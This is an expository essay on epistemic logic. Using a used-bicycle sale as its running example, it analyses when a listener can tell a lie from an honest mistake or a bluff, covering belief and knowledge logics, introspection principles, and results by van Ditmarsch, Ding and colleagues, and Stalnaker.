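# Telling a lie from an honest mistake: what introspection, knowledge and fair-game assumptions allow an addressee to conclude

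## Belief, knowledge and three ways of saying something false

The same false statement may be a lie or an honest mistake, depending on what the speaker believed when she spoke. Epistemic logic, the branch of logic that deals with knowledge and belief, can describe what one person believes about another's beliefs, and logicians have applied it to lying.

A man buying a used bicycle asks the seller whether the brakes are new, and she says they are. A week later, a mechanic tells him they are at least ten years old. The seller may have believed the brakes were old, and lied. She may have believed they were new because the previous owner told her so. Or she may have had no idea and said whatever would sell the bicycle. The buyer now knows that her statement was false, but can he tell which of these happened? If not, what more would he have to know about her or the situation?

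In *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders*, Hans van Ditmarsch (2011) modelled lying as an action that changes what the addressee believes. In the 2014 version, he holds that agents with mere belief cannot tell a lie from an honest mistake, but that the players of a fair game can. A fair game is a situation that starts with common knowledge of who is uncertain about what. Both claims depend on what "belief", "knowledge", "lie" and "tell" mean.

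### Possible states

To describe what someone believes, logicians list the ways things could be, called possible states here and "possible worlds" in most of the literature, and mark which ones she has not ruled out. Jaakko Hintikka made this idea central to the subject in 1962. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives a small example. Zoe cannot see her yard, which may contain a hen, a dog, both or neither, so there are four possible states. The hen always clucks and the dog never barks. Suppose the yard contains a hen and no dog. Zoe hears the clucking and rules out the two states without a hen. This leaves the actual state and the one with both animals. Both include a hen, so she knows there is a hen, but only one includes a dog, so she does not know whether there is a dog.

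A model consists of a set of states, the basic facts that hold in each state, and the states that each agent considers possible from each state. People usually draw this last part as arrows from one state to another. In a given state, an agent believes any statement φ that is true in every state she considers possible from it. The speaker is a and the addressee is b. B_a φ means that a believes φ, K_a φ means that a knows φ, and ¬ means "not".

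Two states are enough to model the seller's beliefs about the brakes. In New the brakes are new, and in Old, the actual state, they are old. If she is honestly mistaken, the arrows from both states lead only to New, so in the actual state she wrongly believes that the brakes are new. If she is lying, the only arrow from each state leads back to that state. If she has no idea, arrows lead from each state to both. The three drawings show the same facts about the brakes and differ only in their arrows.

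A model of the buyer's uncertainty needs more states than that, because he may be unsure about the seller's beliefs as well as about the brakes. It has to contain several states in which the brakes are equally old but the seller's beliefs differ. In general, a model with one agent rarely needs two states with the same basic facts, but a model with two agents needs them to represent what one agent does not know about the other's beliefs.

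### What belief and knowledge require

So far the arrows may lead anywhere. The usual principles restrict them.

| Principle | For belief | For knowledge | In plain words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | B_a φ → ¬B_a ¬φ | K_a φ → ¬K_a ¬φ | She does not believe (or know) both a statement and its negation. |
| Positive introspection | B_a φ → B_a B_a φ | K_a φ → K_a K_a φ | If she believes (knows) something, she believes (knows) that she does. |
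| Negative introspection | ¬B_a φ → B_a ¬B_a φ | ¬K_a φ → K_a ¬K_a φ | If she does not believe (know) something, she believes (knows) that she does not. |
| Truth | not required | K_a φ → φ | What she knows is true. |

Belief that satisfies the first three principles is called KD45, and knowledge that satisfies all four is called S5. Knowledge needs no separate assumption of consistency, because anything known is true and two contradictory statements cannot both be true.

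In terms of arrows, the three principles for belief require that at every state the agent considers at least one state possible, and that at each state she considers possible, she considers exactly the same states possible. This yields introspection. Suppose the seller believes that the brakes are new, so that they are new in every state she considers possible. In each of those states she considers the same states possible, so there too she believes that the brakes are new. Hence she believes that she believes it. If she does not believe that the brakes are new, she considers some state with old brakes possible. She also considers that state possible at every state she considers possible, so she believes that she does not believe it. Knowledge adds the requirement that the actual state is always among those she considers possible. The mistaken seller violates this requirement, since her only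 arrow from Old leads to a different state, so a model of mistakes has to be a model of belief.

These introspection principles are disputed. Timothy Williamson argued against positive introspection for knowledge that rests on slightly inexact observation. Hintikka accepted positive introspection for knowledge but rejected negative introspection. On his account, an agent now considers it possible that she is in a state where she knows more, but in that state she would no longer consider her present ignorance possible. Negative introspection requires this relation of possibility to hold in both directions. It amounts to assuming that the agent has a complete overview of the possibilities and of her own information. That is a natural assumption about the ideal reasoners of game theory and computer science, but a strong one about ordinary people, such as someone selling a bicycle.

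Critics object even more to another feature of the models, which is that an agent believes every logical consequence of what she believes, whatever the arrows are like. No human being does this. For the buyer's question, though, the idealisation does not weaken a negative result. If a buyer who never misses an inference cannot settle whether the seller lied, a real buyer with the same information can only guess. A positive result is weaker, because a real buyer may fail to draw the conclusion that an ideal one would draw.

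Giving each agent both belief and knowledge in one model can rule out a common honest mistake. Assume that knowledge obeys S5, that beliefs are consistent, and that agents believe what they know. If the seller does not know that the brakes are new, then by negative introspection she knows that she does not know it. She therefore believes that she does not know it, and since her beliefs are consistent, she does not believe that she knows it. It follows that a seller who believes she knows the brakes are new is always right, a result that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on epistemic logic credits to Voorbraak in 1993. The model therefore excludes a seller who has mixed up two bicycles and is wrongly sure she knows the brakes are new. It is safer to keep models of belief and models of knowledge separate. Van Ditmarsch works with belief because lies produce false beliefs.

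### Mutual and common knowledge

What the buyer can conclude also depends on what each of the two knows about the other's knowledge. A statement is mutual knowledge in a group if everyone in the group knows it. It is second-order mutual knowledge if everyone also knows that everyone knows it. Common knowledge is mutual knowledge of every order. In a model, φ is common knowledge in a state if φ is true in every state reachable from there by following any number of arrows belonging to any members of the group. The philosopher David Lewis argued that social conventions rest on common knowledge. A driver who knows that red means stop also needs to know that the other drivers know it, and that they know that the rest know it.

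A lie can go undetected when the addressee knows the truth (first-order knowledge) but does not know that the speaker knows it (second-order knowledge). The encyclopedia has a three-state model that fits the bicycle example. In the first state, the actual one, the brakes are old and the seller knows it. In the second they are old, but she does not know whether they are. In the third they are new, and again she does not know. The seller can tell the first state from the other two but cannot tell the second from the third. The buyer, who has been to the mechanic, can tell the third from the other two but cannot tell the first from the second. In the actual state both of them know that the brakes are old, so this is mutual knowledge. But the buyer does not know that the seller knows it, because for all he knows they are in the second state.

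### Lie, bluff and honest mistake

The three cases in the bicycle story now have exact definitions. Suppose that a says φ to b.

- She lies if she believes that φ is false: B_a ¬φ.
- She bluffs if she believes neither φ nor its negation: ¬B_a φ ∧ ¬B_a ¬φ.
- She makes an honest mistake if she believes φ and φ is false: ¬φ ∧ B_a φ.

The first two are van Ditmarsch's conditions for a lying and a bluffing announcement. His third kind, the truthful announcement, requires only B_a φ. He distinguishes "truthful" from "true", and an honest mistake is an announcement that is truthful but false. He also considers a wider notion of bluffing that requires only that the speaker not believe what she says, which would make every lie a bluff. He prefers the narrower notion because people commonly regard saying what you believe to be false as worse than, or at least different from, saying what you merely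 do not believe.

If φ is false, the seller falls under exactly one of the three headings, because her beliefs are consistent. Bluffing is probably common wherever people have to talk about things they know little about. Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014), in *A Formal Account of Dishonesty*, give the example of a financial consultant who is paid by the hour and recommends buying stocks without any belief about whether that is the best strategy. They use the same condition on belief as van Ditmarsch but call the result bullshit, following the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A buyer who has ruled out an honest mistake therefore can't yet conclude that the seller lied, because she may have been bluffing.

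On this definition a lie can be true. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner named Ibbieta tries to mislead his interrogators by telling them that his comrade Gris is hiding in the cemetery. Ibbieta believes this is false, but Gris happens to be there. We can set such cases aside here, because the addressee's question arises when he learns that what he heard was false.

Philosophers do not agree on a definition of lying. The traditional one, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), has four conditions: the speaker makes a statement, she believes it to be false, she makes it to another person, and she intends that person to believe it. The second condition is not much disputed. According to Viebahn, in *What does it take to tell a lie?*, most participants in the debate accept that lying requires asserting something one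 disbelieves, though he leaves open whether "disbelieve" means taking the statement to be false or only not taking it to be true. Some philosophers choose the looser reading. Seana Shiffrin, for example, counts people as liars if they assert without qualification something they are agnostic about, which this report calls bluffing.

Whether lying requires an intention to deceive is more contested. Arnold Isenberg and Bernard Williams are among those who say it does, though for Williams it is enough that the speaker means to deceive about her own belief. Thomas Carson, Roy Sorensen and Andreas Stokke are among those who say it does not. Their standard example is a witness who gives false testimony because he fears the defendant, without wanting anyone to believe him. It is hard to deny that he lies. Among logicians, Sakama and colleagues include the intention in their formula for a lie, while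 van Ditmarsch deliberately leaves it out and treats only the beliefs.

Leaving out the intention to deceive makes the buyer's task easier. Under the stricter definition, a lie requires both a statement the speaker believes to be false and an intention to deceive, so he has to establish both before he may call the seller a liar. If he cannot establish that she believed the brakes to be old, he cannot conclude that she lied under the stricter definition either. The negative results therefore carry over to that definition, but the positive ones do not without some further argument about what she intended.

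Carson and Jennifer Saul define lying so that the statement must be false. Chernak, Dietrich and colleagues (2021) hold that experimental evidence supports this requirement for the ordinary concept, and they also discuss the hypothesis that to lie is to assert what you know to be false. In the notation above, this replaces B_a ¬φ with K_a ¬φ, which implies that the statement is false, since whatever one knows is true. On this definition, Ibbieta would not have lied. Nor would a seller who believed on poor evidence that the brakes were old, if poor evidence is not enough for knowledge. This second consequence does matter to the buyer, because he would have to judge how good her reasons were, and not only what she believed, as under the simpler definition.

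Children give more weight to falsity when judging whether a statement is a lie. In *If someone is wrong but sincere, is it a lie?*, a study of 194 children who judged short comics, five- and six-year-olds were more likely than nine- and ten-year-olds to call objectively false statements lies. Someone who judges this way does not face the buyer's question, because the mechanic's report would already have settled it.

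### Two ways of failing to tell

The addressee's verdict is his conclusion about which of the three kinds of false statement the speaker made. The claim that he "cannot tell" a lie from an honest mistake has two possible meanings.

The buyer may reach no verdict. He then considers it possible that the seller believed the brakes were old, and also possible that she believed they were new. He believes neither that she lied nor that she did not, so ¬B_b B_a ¬φ and ¬B_b ¬B_a ¬φ both hold. Van Ditmarsch describes a sceptical addressee in this position, who already believed the opposite of what he hears and has to decide whether the speaker is mistaken, bluffing or lying.

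The buyer may also reach a wrong verdict. Suppose a friend has told him that the seller is a crook. After visiting the mechanic, he is certain that the seller lied, when in fact the previous owner had fooled her. Then B_b B_a ¬φ holds but B_a ¬φ does not. He has no doubt, and he cannot detect the error by examining his own beliefs, because they are consistent and he believes that he holds them, just as if he had been right.

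Knowledge excludes the second failure, because the buyer can know that she lied only if she did lie. An addressee who concludes only what he knows may reach no verdict, but he can't reach a wrong one. With mere belief both failures are possible, and they affect the person accused very differently.

Someone can also correctly judge a statement to be a lie without being able to tell lies from mistakes. A man who takes every false statement for a lie will be right about every liar he meets, but he would have called the seller a liar even if the seller had been honestly mistaken. To tell the two apart, he needs information that fits one and rules out the other.

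## Why introspection helps the speaker but not the addressee

The seller of the bicycle has an easier question to answer than the buyer because she only has to consult her own beliefs, which always gives an introspective agent the right answer. The buyer has to form beliefs about the seller's beliefs, and the introspection principles do not connect one person's beliefs with another's.

### The speaker and her own lie

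Let p be the statement that the brakes are new, and suppose that the seller, a, says p. She may believe p, believe that it is false, or believe neither. In each case, the introspection principles guarantee that she is convinced that she has that attitude.

She also cannot believe that she has a belief she lacks. If she believed that she believed p but did not believe p, then by negative introspection she would also believe that she did not believe p, and her beliefs would be inconsistent. So B_a B_a p is true exactly when B_a p is, and a is never wrong about her own beliefs. This is why van Ditmarsch can write that "the liar knows that he is lying", although the only attitude in his logic is belief.

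A speaker who is aware of lying must also be aware of having said p. Sakama and colleagues adopt a separate principle that anyone who communicates something believes she is communicating it. From this principle and positive introspection, they derive that a sincere speaker believes she is sincere. The same two principles imply that a liar believes she is lying.

The speaker still cannot tell whether her sincere statement is true or an honest mistake. To believe that she was making an honest mistake, she would have to believe both that p is false and that she believes p. Believing that she believes p implies that she does believe p, so her beliefs would again be inconsistent. A mistaken seller therefore believes she is right. Once she hears the mechanic's report, if she remembers what she believed at the time, she can work out that she made a mistake and did not lie.

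### A liar who does not know it

All this depends on introspection. A model with three states can describe a seller whose beliefs are consistent but not introspective. In the first state, which is the actual one, the brakes are old and she considers only the second state possible. In the second state, the brakes are also old, but she considers only the third state possible. In the third state, the brakes are new and she considers only that state possible.

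In the actual state, she considers only the second state possible. The brakes are old in that state, so she believes that they are old, and she is lying if she says that they are new. But in the second state she believes that they are new. In the actual state she therefore believes that she believes they are new, and thinks she is being sincere. Self-deception may be something like this. For example, a seller might drop her price because the brakes are worn, yet still insist, even to herself, that she thinks they are new.

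The same model is a counterexample to a law in the 2011 version of van Ditmarsch's system, which he claims is sound and complete both for models with no restrictions on belief and for introspective ones. According to the law, a liar believes ψ after her lie if and only if she believed beforehand that ψ would hold after it. The seller believes beforehand that she does not meet the conditions for lying. "If I lie, ψ will hold afterwards" is then trivially true in every state she considers possible, even if ψ is a contradiction. The law therefore implies that she believes a contradiction after lying. But a lie in this system leaves the speaker's own arrows unchanged, so she still believes no contradiction. The law needs positive introspection, and so does the remark about the liar who knows that he is lying.

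The speaker's advantage also depends on defining lies by belief. Suppose instead that to lie is to assert what one knows to be false. *Logic 2*, a textbook on modal logic, presents arguments against both introspection principles for knowledge. The argument against positive introspection assumes that someone knows a thing only if she could not easily have been wrong about it, so it must be true in all sufficiently similar situations. To know that she knows it, she would have to know it in all those situations too, so it would also have to be true in every situation similar to any of them, including some that may not be similar to her own. So a seller can know that the brakes are old without knowing that she knows it, and can then lie about them without knowing that she is lying. *Logic 2* also describes an account of knowledge on which positive introspection holds, so the argument is not decisive.

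The argument against negative introspection relies on cases where someone has misleading evidence. Suppose the brakes are new, but the seller has seen a forged invoice and believes she knows that they are old. She doesn't know this, because it is false, and she doesn't know that she doesn't know it. If she tells the buyer that the brakes are new, she is not lying by the knowledge definition, although she is convinced that she is. Defining lies by what the speaker believes avoids this problem and allows an introspective speaker to be certain whether she is lying.

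### An addressee without a verdict

Van Ditmarsch writes that an addressee whose beliefs satisfy KD45 cannot distinguish a lie from a mistake when speaker a tells him that p, because he may be wrong both about p and about what she believes about p. He can still form a belief about which it is. He takes her to be mistaken if he believes that p is false and that she believes p, and he takes her to be lying if he believes that she believes p to be false. The second condition does not depend on his own opinion of p, so he may think she is lying and still believe that p is true.

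Van Ditmarsch treats the claim as obvious and gives no proof, but a model with three states is enough to prove it. The addressee, b, is the buyer.

| State | The brakes are | a considers possible | b considers possible | If a says that they are new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | old | w1 | w1, w2 | she lies |
| w2 | old | w3 | w1, w2 | she makes an honest mistake |
| w3 | new | w3 | w1, w2 | she is sincere and right |

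The arrows must meet the two conditions for KD45 belief. In every state, an agent must consider at least one state possible, and in each state she considers possible, she must consider exactly the same states possible as in the original state. In w1, a considers only w1 possible, and in w2 and w3 she considers only w3 possible. In every state, b considers w1 and w2 possible. Both agents meet both conditions, so their beliefs are consistent and introspective in all three states. Because the arrows lead only to these states, it is common knowledge that both agents are introspective.

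Suppose that w1 is the actual state and that a says the brakes are new. In both states that b considers possible they are old, so he is sure that her statement is false. In w1 she believes that it is false, and in w2 she believes that it is true. Hence b neither believes that she lied nor believes that she did not, and he has no verdict. Hearing her say it does not help, because a liar and an honestly mistaken seller would both have said the same thing. (This assumes that he dismisses the statement and keeps his beliefs as they are. Other ways of reacting can change them.)

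The beliefs of b are the same in w1 and w2, because in either state he believes a statement if and only if it is true in both. Any rule for reaching a verdict from his own beliefs would therefore give the same result for the liar as for the honest seller.

In w1 and w2 the buyer has no false beliefs, since the actual state is among those he considers possible. He is right about the brakes and right that the seller is either lying or mistaken. This failure therefore does not depend on the possibility that the addressee is mistaken, which is the reason van Ditmarsch gives. That possibility does matter in w3, where the seller honestly and correctly says that the brakes are new, but the buyer believes she is either lying or mistaken.

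This model leaves out bluffing, because b is sure that a has an opinion about the brakes. We can add it with two more states, w4, where the brakes are old, and w5, where they are new. In both of these states, a considers w4 and w5 possible. In every state of the model, b considers w1, w2 and w4 possible. All beliefs remain consistent and introspective, and b now has three explanations to choose from.

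### An addressee with the wrong verdict

Suppose we change only b's arrows in the three-state model, so that he considers only w1 possible from every state. The conditions for consistent and introspective belief still hold. If w2 is the actual state, the brakes are old, but the seller honestly believes that they are new and says so. The buyer correctly believes that the brakes are old, but wrongly believes that the seller thinks so too. He therefore concludes that an honest speaker is lying, and a second visit to the mechanic would only confirm that the brakes are old.

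The opposite error is also possible. If b considers only w2 possible from every state, and w1 is the actual state, he takes a liar to be honestly mistaken.

In the first of these cases, the seller is aware of what b thinks of her. She considers only w3 possible, and in w3 he considers only w1 possible, so she correctly believes that he takes her for a liar. He is wrong about her, but it is common knowledge between them that he holds this opinion, because he holds it in all three states.

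In both models, introspection makes b right about whether he holds a verdict, and which one, so he can correctly say what he thinks of the seller. But whether she lied depends on a's arrows, and b's introspection concerns only his own.

An introspective addressee is certain that his verdict is correct. In KD45, B_b(B_b ψ → ψ) holds for every statement ψ, so b always believes that if he believes ψ, then ψ is true. If he does believe ψ, he also believes this conditional, because it follows from ψ. If he does not believe ψ, he believes that he does not, and the conditional again follows. Let ψ be the statement that the seller believed the brakes were old. Even when he is wrong, the buyer is certain that if he takes her for a liar, she is one. Actual people often concede that they might be misjudging someone, but an agent in these models cannot have that doubt about anything he believes, because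 believing something means considering no state possible in which it is false.

He also knows that the seller is introspective. In the original model, this makes him sure that she could tell him whether she lied, but it does not help him work out whether she did.

If the buyer knows that the seller knows the brakes are old, then the buyer also knows they are old. *Logic 2* derives this from the principle that whatever the seller knows is true. No such principle holds for belief, so the buyer can believe that the seller believes the brakes are old while himself believing that they are new.

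### What introspection can add

The argument so far has rested on particular models. *When Do Introspection Axioms Matter for Multi-Agent Epistemic Reasoning?* (Ding, Holliday and Zhang, 2019) proves a general result about what anyone can derive from introspection when several agents are involved.

The result concerns agent-alternating formulas, in which an operator for an agent occurs within the scope of another operator for the same agent only if an operator for a different agent comes between them. For example, B_a B_b B_a p and B_a(p ∧ B_b q) are agent-alternating, but B_a B_a p is not. B_a(B_b B_a p ∧ B_a q) is not agent-alternating either, because B_a q is directly within the scope of the outer B_a.

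In the logic KD, beliefs are consistent and closed under logical consequence but need not be introspective. Adding both introspection principles gives KD45. The theorem for belief is that every agent-alternating formula provable in KD45 is already provable in KD. The same holds if we drop the consistency requirement from both logics.

If p is a plain matter of fact, such as the age of the brakes, the theorem applies to all the formulas for the buyer's verdicts.

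| Meaning | Formula | Agent-alternating |
|---|---|---|
| b takes a to be lying | B_b B_a ¬p | yes |
| b takes a to be honestly mistaken | B_b(¬p ∧ B_a p) | yes |
| b takes a to be bluffing | B_b(¬B_a p ∧ ¬B_a ¬p) | yes |
| b has no verdict on whether a lied | ¬B_b B_a ¬p ∧ ¬B_b ¬B_a ¬p | yes |
| If b takes a to be lying, she is | B_b B_a ¬p → B_a ¬p | yes |
| a believes that she believes p to be false | B_a B_a ¬p | no |
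| b believes that he takes a to be lying | B_b B_b B_a ¬p | no |

Introspection makes the speaker aware of her lie and the addressee aware of his verdict, as the last two rows show, but it does not help him reach that verdict. Suppose the buyer argues from a finite list of agent-alternating premises to the conclusion that the seller lied. The implication from these premises to this conclusion is itself agent-alternating, so if he can prove it with introspection, he can also prove it without. If the seller makes a statement about her own beliefs, p is replaced by a formula that already contains B_a, and the verdict may no longer be agent-alternating.

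The proof also shows why. Ding and colleagues start with any model in which beliefs are consistent and consider the walks along its arrows that never follow the same agent's arrows twice in a row. Each walk becomes a state of a new model, with the same basic facts as the state where the walk ends. If a walk has just followed one of a's arrows, we never need to know where a's arrows lead next to evaluate an agent-alternating formula. They can therefore choose where those arrows lead, and they let a consider the same states possible as she did one step earlier. This makes her beliefs introspective without changing the truth of any agent-alternating formula at the starting point. When the original model has a seller who lies without knowing it, the new model has a seller who lies and knows it. If the buyer took the seller for a liar in the original model, he still does in the new one.

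The corresponding claim is false for knowledge. In a logic where whatever an agent knows is true, adding positive introspection makes more agent-alternating formulas provable. One of the paper's examples, rewritten in terms of K, is K_a q → K_a ¬K_b ¬K_a q. If q is the statement that the brakes are old and the seller knows q, then by positive introspection she knows that she knows it. Nobody can know something false, so whenever she knows q, the buyer does not know that she is ignorant of it. She can work this out, so she knows that he does not know that she is ignorant. With belief, the argument fails at the second step, because the buyer can believe that she is ignorant when she is not.

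Even for knowledge, introspection adds nothing if we restrict the formulas further, to those in which no operator for an agent occurs anywhere within the scope of another for the same agent. Ding and colleagues call these formulas agent-nonrepeating and point out that they can express very little. With two agents, they allow at most two levels of knowledge, as in K_b K_a ¬p, which means that b knows that a knows p to be false. The theorem does not cover K_b(¬p ∧ B_a p), b's knowledge that the speaker a is honestly mistaken, because this formula combines knowledge with belief and the theorem's language has only one operator for each agent.

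Ding and colleagues show that the theorem for belief no longer holds once the language can express common belief. This further limit matters for fair games, which start with common knowledge. If p is common belief, then a believes that she believes p, so a statement about common belief can imply B_a B_a p even though the nesting isn't written out. One of their examples is the principle that if a is undecided about p, it cannot be common belief that if p is true, then p is common belief. This follows from negative introspection and is not provable without it. They also mention Robert Aumann's theorem that people who start from the same probabilities cannot knowingly go on disagreeing, which fails without positive introspection. So we cannot use the theorem for belief to dismiss introspection as irrelevant in a fair game. The negative claim still holds, because the three-state models prove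 it directly.

The muddy children puzzle, which Ding and colleagues work through without using any introspection principle, suggests that knowing what the seller has seen could lead the buyer to a verdict where introspection does not. Three children can see each other's foreheads but not their own. The first and second have mud on theirs. A parent announces that at least one child is muddy and asks any child who knows she is muddy to step forward, but nobody does. The first child sees that the third is clean, and reasons that if she were clean herself, the second would have seen two clean foreheads and stepped forward. So she must be muddy. She can infer this from the second child's response because she knows what the second child can see. The buyer has no comparable premise, since he does not know whether the seller ever looked at the brakes.

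## Statements about the speaker's own mind

Suppose the seller had said "I believe the brakes are new" instead of "The brakes are new". She would then be talking about her own beliefs, the one subject on which introspection makes her an authority. If the buyer finds out that this statement was false, he can conclude that she lied.

### Why a false "I believe" is a lie

If a speaker's beliefs are consistent and introspective, she cannot be honestly mistaken in saying "I believe ψ", whatever statement ψ is. She would have to lack the belief and yet believe that she has it (¬B_a ψ ∧ B_a B_a ψ). But if she lacks the belief, then by negative introspection she believes that she lacks it (B_a ¬B_a ψ), and consistency rules out also believing that she has it. She is then lying by definition, because she believes that what she says is false. She cannot be bluffing, because a bluffer has no opinion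 on whether what she says is true.

False denials work the same way. If she says "I don't believe the brakes are old" when she does believe it, then by positive introspection she believes that she believes it, so she is again lying. This argument does not need negative introspection, the more controversial of the two principles.

To conclude that the speaker lied, the buyer must know that her report is false, K_b ¬B_a ψ, and that she is introspective about ψ, K_b(¬B_a ψ → B_a ¬B_a ψ). It follows that K_b B_a ¬B_a ψ, which means he knows that she believes she does not believe ψ, and so he knows that she lied. He need not be introspective himself, and she need not have any idea what he knows. The theorem of Ding and colleagues does not rule this out, because the formula for this conclusion has one of a's operators directly inside another and so is not agent-alternating.

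It is hard to show that a report of belief is false. The mechanic can only tell the buyer how old the brakes are, and "I believe the brakes are new" was true if the seller believed it, however old they were. The buyer needs evidence about her state of mind, such as a message she sent a friend that morning saying she had no idea how old the brakes were. With that message, he could have ruled out an honest mistake even if she had simply said "The brakes are new". Because she said "I believe", he can also rule out a bluff.

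The result also covers only statements about what the speaker believes now. If the buyer takes her to court and she testifies that she believed the brakes were new at the time, she may be misremembering. The introspection principles relate her beliefs to her beliefs about them at the same moment, so they do not guarantee that she remembers in June what she believed in March.

### When "I believe" is only a way of speaking

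Van Ditmarsch himself raises an objection to this result. People often say "I believe p" when they mean p. A seller who is asked whether the brakes are new and answers "I believe so" is talking about the brakes. If she has no idea, it seems natural to call this bluffing, but the definition counts it as lying, because she is convinced that she does not believe they are new.

To deal with such cases, he introduces strict lying, which removes the outer belief operator from the statement before applying the definition. A speaker who says "I believe ψ" tells a strict lie only if she believes that ψ is false, B_a ¬ψ. Believing that she does not believe ψ is not enough. The table shows what this changes when the brakes are in fact old.

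| The seller | "The brakes are new" | "I believe the brakes are new", taken literally | "I believe the brakes are new", with the operator stripped |
|---|---|---|---|
| believes they are new | honest mistake | true | honest mistake |
| has no idea | bluff | lie | bluff |
| believes they are old | lie | lie | lie |

If "I believe" adds nothing to the seller's statement, she has claimed only that the brakes are new. A buyer who learns that she did not believe this can still rule out an honest mistake, but he cannot tell a lie from a bluff. If he learns only that the brakes are old, he is in the same position as after the mechanic's report. The literal reading, on which she is describing her own belief, is more plausible when her state of mind is at issue, for instance when he asks her what she really thinks. The positive result holds for exchanges of that kind.

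"I believe" can also express doubt. In *Logic and Topology for Knowledge, Knowability, and Belief*, Bjorndahl and Özgün (2016) contrast someone who believes that Mary is in her office but isn't sure with someone who believes that nothing can travel faster than light. Only the second comes close to belief as the models define it, which leaves no room for doubt. If we read the seller's "believe" in this strong sense, she would be lying when she said "I believe they're new, but I'm not sure", even though she had told the buyer exactly what she thought.

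The remedy is to give the weaker attitude its own operator. *Knowledge, Belief, Normality, and Introspection* holds more generally, following Wolfgang Lenzen, that there are many concepts of belief and that each needs its own logic. If "I believe" means "I think it likely", the derivation is still valid, provided that a speaker who does not think something likely believes that she does not think it likely.

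### Claims to know

Now suppose the seller says "I know the brakes are new", and let ψ stand for "the brakes are new". Assume that knowledge obeys S5, that agents believe what they know, and that beliefs are consistent. Under these assumptions, Voorbraak's theorem holds: anyone who believes that she knows something does know it. An honest mistake is therefore impossible here too. If the seller does not know ψ, she knows that she does not, and therefore believes that she does not (B_a ¬K_a ψ), so a false "I know" is always a lie.

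Suppose a seller says "I know the brakes are new," and a mechanic then tells the buyer they are old. Nobody can know something false, so the seller did not know the brakes were new. In a logic where any false claim to know something is a lie, the mechanic's report is enough for the buyer to conclude that she lied. Such a logic assumes too much, because a seller whom the previous owner had fooled might say the same thing in good faith.

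The two-state model of the honestly mistaken seller shows the problem with using S5 for knowledge. Her belief arrows from both Old and New lead only to New. She believes whatever she knows, so every belief arrow is also a knowledge arrow, and there is a knowledge arrow from Old to New. In S5, knowledge arrows run in both directions, so there is also one from New to Old. So even in New, where she would be right, she does not know that the brakes are new. Since New is the only state she considers possible, she is certain that they are new and equally certain that she does not know it, which few people who have been fooled would say of themselves.

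Such a combination is reasonable in one sense of "know". Bjorndahl and Özgün describe a conception on which an agent knows something when her evidence rules out every alternative. A card player who holds three aces knows in this sense that her opponent does not hold two. They point out that someone can be certain of something without being certain that her evidence guarantees it. They also assume that agents cannot be wrong about what evidence they have or what it entails. If the seller uses "know" in this sense and meets that assumption, "I know they're new" is a claim about her evidence, and she is aware when the claim is false. This sense suits card games and riddles in which a player announces "I know your number", but it suits a bicycle sale much less well, since the seller may mistake a forged invoice for conclusive proof.

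Stalnaker's *On Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (2006) proposes a logic that allows for the fooled seller. In Bjorndahl and Özgün's presentation of it, agents know only truths and know that they know them, but when they don't know something, they need not know that they don't. Their beliefs are consistent, they believe what they know, and they know what they believe and what they do not believe. The distinctive axiom is B_a ψ → B_a K_a ψ, which means that whoever believes something believes that she knows it. Belief here is certainty, which the person who has it cannot tell apart from knowledge.

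In the two-state model, we need only remove the knowledge arrow from New to Old. The seller then knows in New that the brakes are new. In Old, the actual state, the brakes are not new, so she does not know that they are. But she considers only New possible, so she believes that she knows they are new. She also does not know that she lacks this knowledge. If she did, she would also believe that she lacked it, and her beliefs would be inconsistent. When she says "I know they're new", she is making an honest mistake.

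The mechanic's report no longer settles whether the seller lied, but evidence about her beliefs still does. If the buyer learns that she was not convinced the brakes were new, he can conclude that her "I know" was a lie, whether she thought they were old or had no idea. In this logic, she knew that she was not convinced, and since knowledge implies belief, she also knew that she did not know they were new. As with "I believe" taken literally, the statement cannot be a bluff.

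One must choose between the two logics because their combined principles imply that nobody is ever mistaken. If whoever believes something believes that she knows it, and whoever believes that she knows something does know it, then every belief is knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on epistemic logic, Kraus and Lehmann pointed out this consequence in 1986, and van der Hoek showed in 1993 that giving up any one of the principles responsible is enough to avoid it.

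San's *KK, Knowledge, Knowability* describes a nearly unanimous consensus against negative introspection for knowledge, even among philosophers who accept positive introspection. Fervari and Velázquez-Quesada's *Introspection as an Action in Relational Models* (2019) reports Hintikka's reason for rejecting it: together with the truth of what is known, it would let people discover facts by reflection alone. If the seller's knowledge did not rule out that she knows the brakes are new, then they would have to be new, and she could find this out without looking at them.

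A buyer might fall back on the weaker principle that anyone who does not know something could come to know that she does not. Then the fooled seller could have found out that she did not know, even if she had not done so. But San proves that this principle and its positive counterpart, that anyone who knows something could come to know that she knows it, together entail both full introspection principles for knowledge. Anyone who accepts both weak principles is therefore committed to S5.

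Suppose the seller knows how old the brakes are but says "I don't know." In S5 she knows that she knows, so she is lying. She is also lying in Stalnaker's logic, even without positive introspection for knowledge, because she believes what she knows and therefore believes that she knows it. This conclusion is plausible for someone selling a bicycle, but there are exceptions. Fervari and Velázquez-Quesada mention an agent who knows the answer to a question, fails to produce it when asked, and produces it a moment later. If she had said "I don't know" at first, she would have said something false in good faith.

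### Do people know their own beliefs?

The result for "I believe" does not depend on S5 knowledge. *Knowledge, Belief, Normality, and Introspection* shows that Stalnaker's axioms still yield consistent, introspective belief when knowledge is not even positively introspective. But the axioms assume that people have privileged access to their own beliefs, which some dispute.

People have no views about most things they have never thought of. *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief (2015)* suggests, for example, that a reader who has never heard of Moore's paradox probably did not know, before opening the book, that she did not know what it was. But a speaker who says "I believe ψ" has just thought of ψ, so this kind of unawareness does not explain how she could be honestly wrong about whether she believes it.

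Timothy Williamson argues more generally against the idea that some states of mind are luminous, meaning that whoever is in one is in a position to know it. His example is a person who feels cold at dawn and warms up very slowly, but the argument can be adapted to belief. The seller is convinced in the morning that the brakes are new, and her conviction fades so gradually that she never notices a change from one minute to the next, but it is gone by evening. Suppose that whenever she is convinced, she can know that she is. To know this at a given minute, she must still be convinced a minute later, because otherwise she could too easily have been wrong. But then if she is convinced at one minute, she is also convinced at the next, and so she is still convinced in the evening, which contradicts the story. So at some point she is convinced without being in a position to know it. If her conviction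 instead grows just as gradually over the day, at some point she is not convinced and cannot know that she isn't.

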